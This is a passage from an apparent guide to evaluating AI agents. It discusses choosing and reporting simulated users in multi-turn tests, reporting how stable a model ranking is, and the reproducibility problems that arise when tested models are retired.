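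General guidance is weaker on how to simulate the user. The International Network defines multi-turn evaluations in its glossary but gives no advice on choosing or recording a simulated customer. Research on simulators fills some of this gap. Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several user models. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues report a simulator's realism alongside its effect on each agent and its agreement with a reference ranking, because a good result on one measure can hide a problem with another.

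*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) recommends reporting the date of a ranking and how stable it is. Its own audit gives a reason for caution: only one of the seven claims and assumptions it examined remained strongly supported, and it found the problems without any new data. For two models, one measure of stability is how often A stays ahead when the evaluator repeatedly resamples the tasks. In the single-run result above, that would be about 96% of the time. This percentage sounds more conclusive than an interval that includes zero, so the report should give both.

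The same audit found that, by August 2026, ten of the fifteen models it named could no longer be queried. A team that wants to repeat the broadband test a year later may face the same problem with A, B, the grader or a simulator. Using at least one simulator with downloadable weights would help. If the tested models disappear, the team can still regrade the saved conversations but can't hold new ones.
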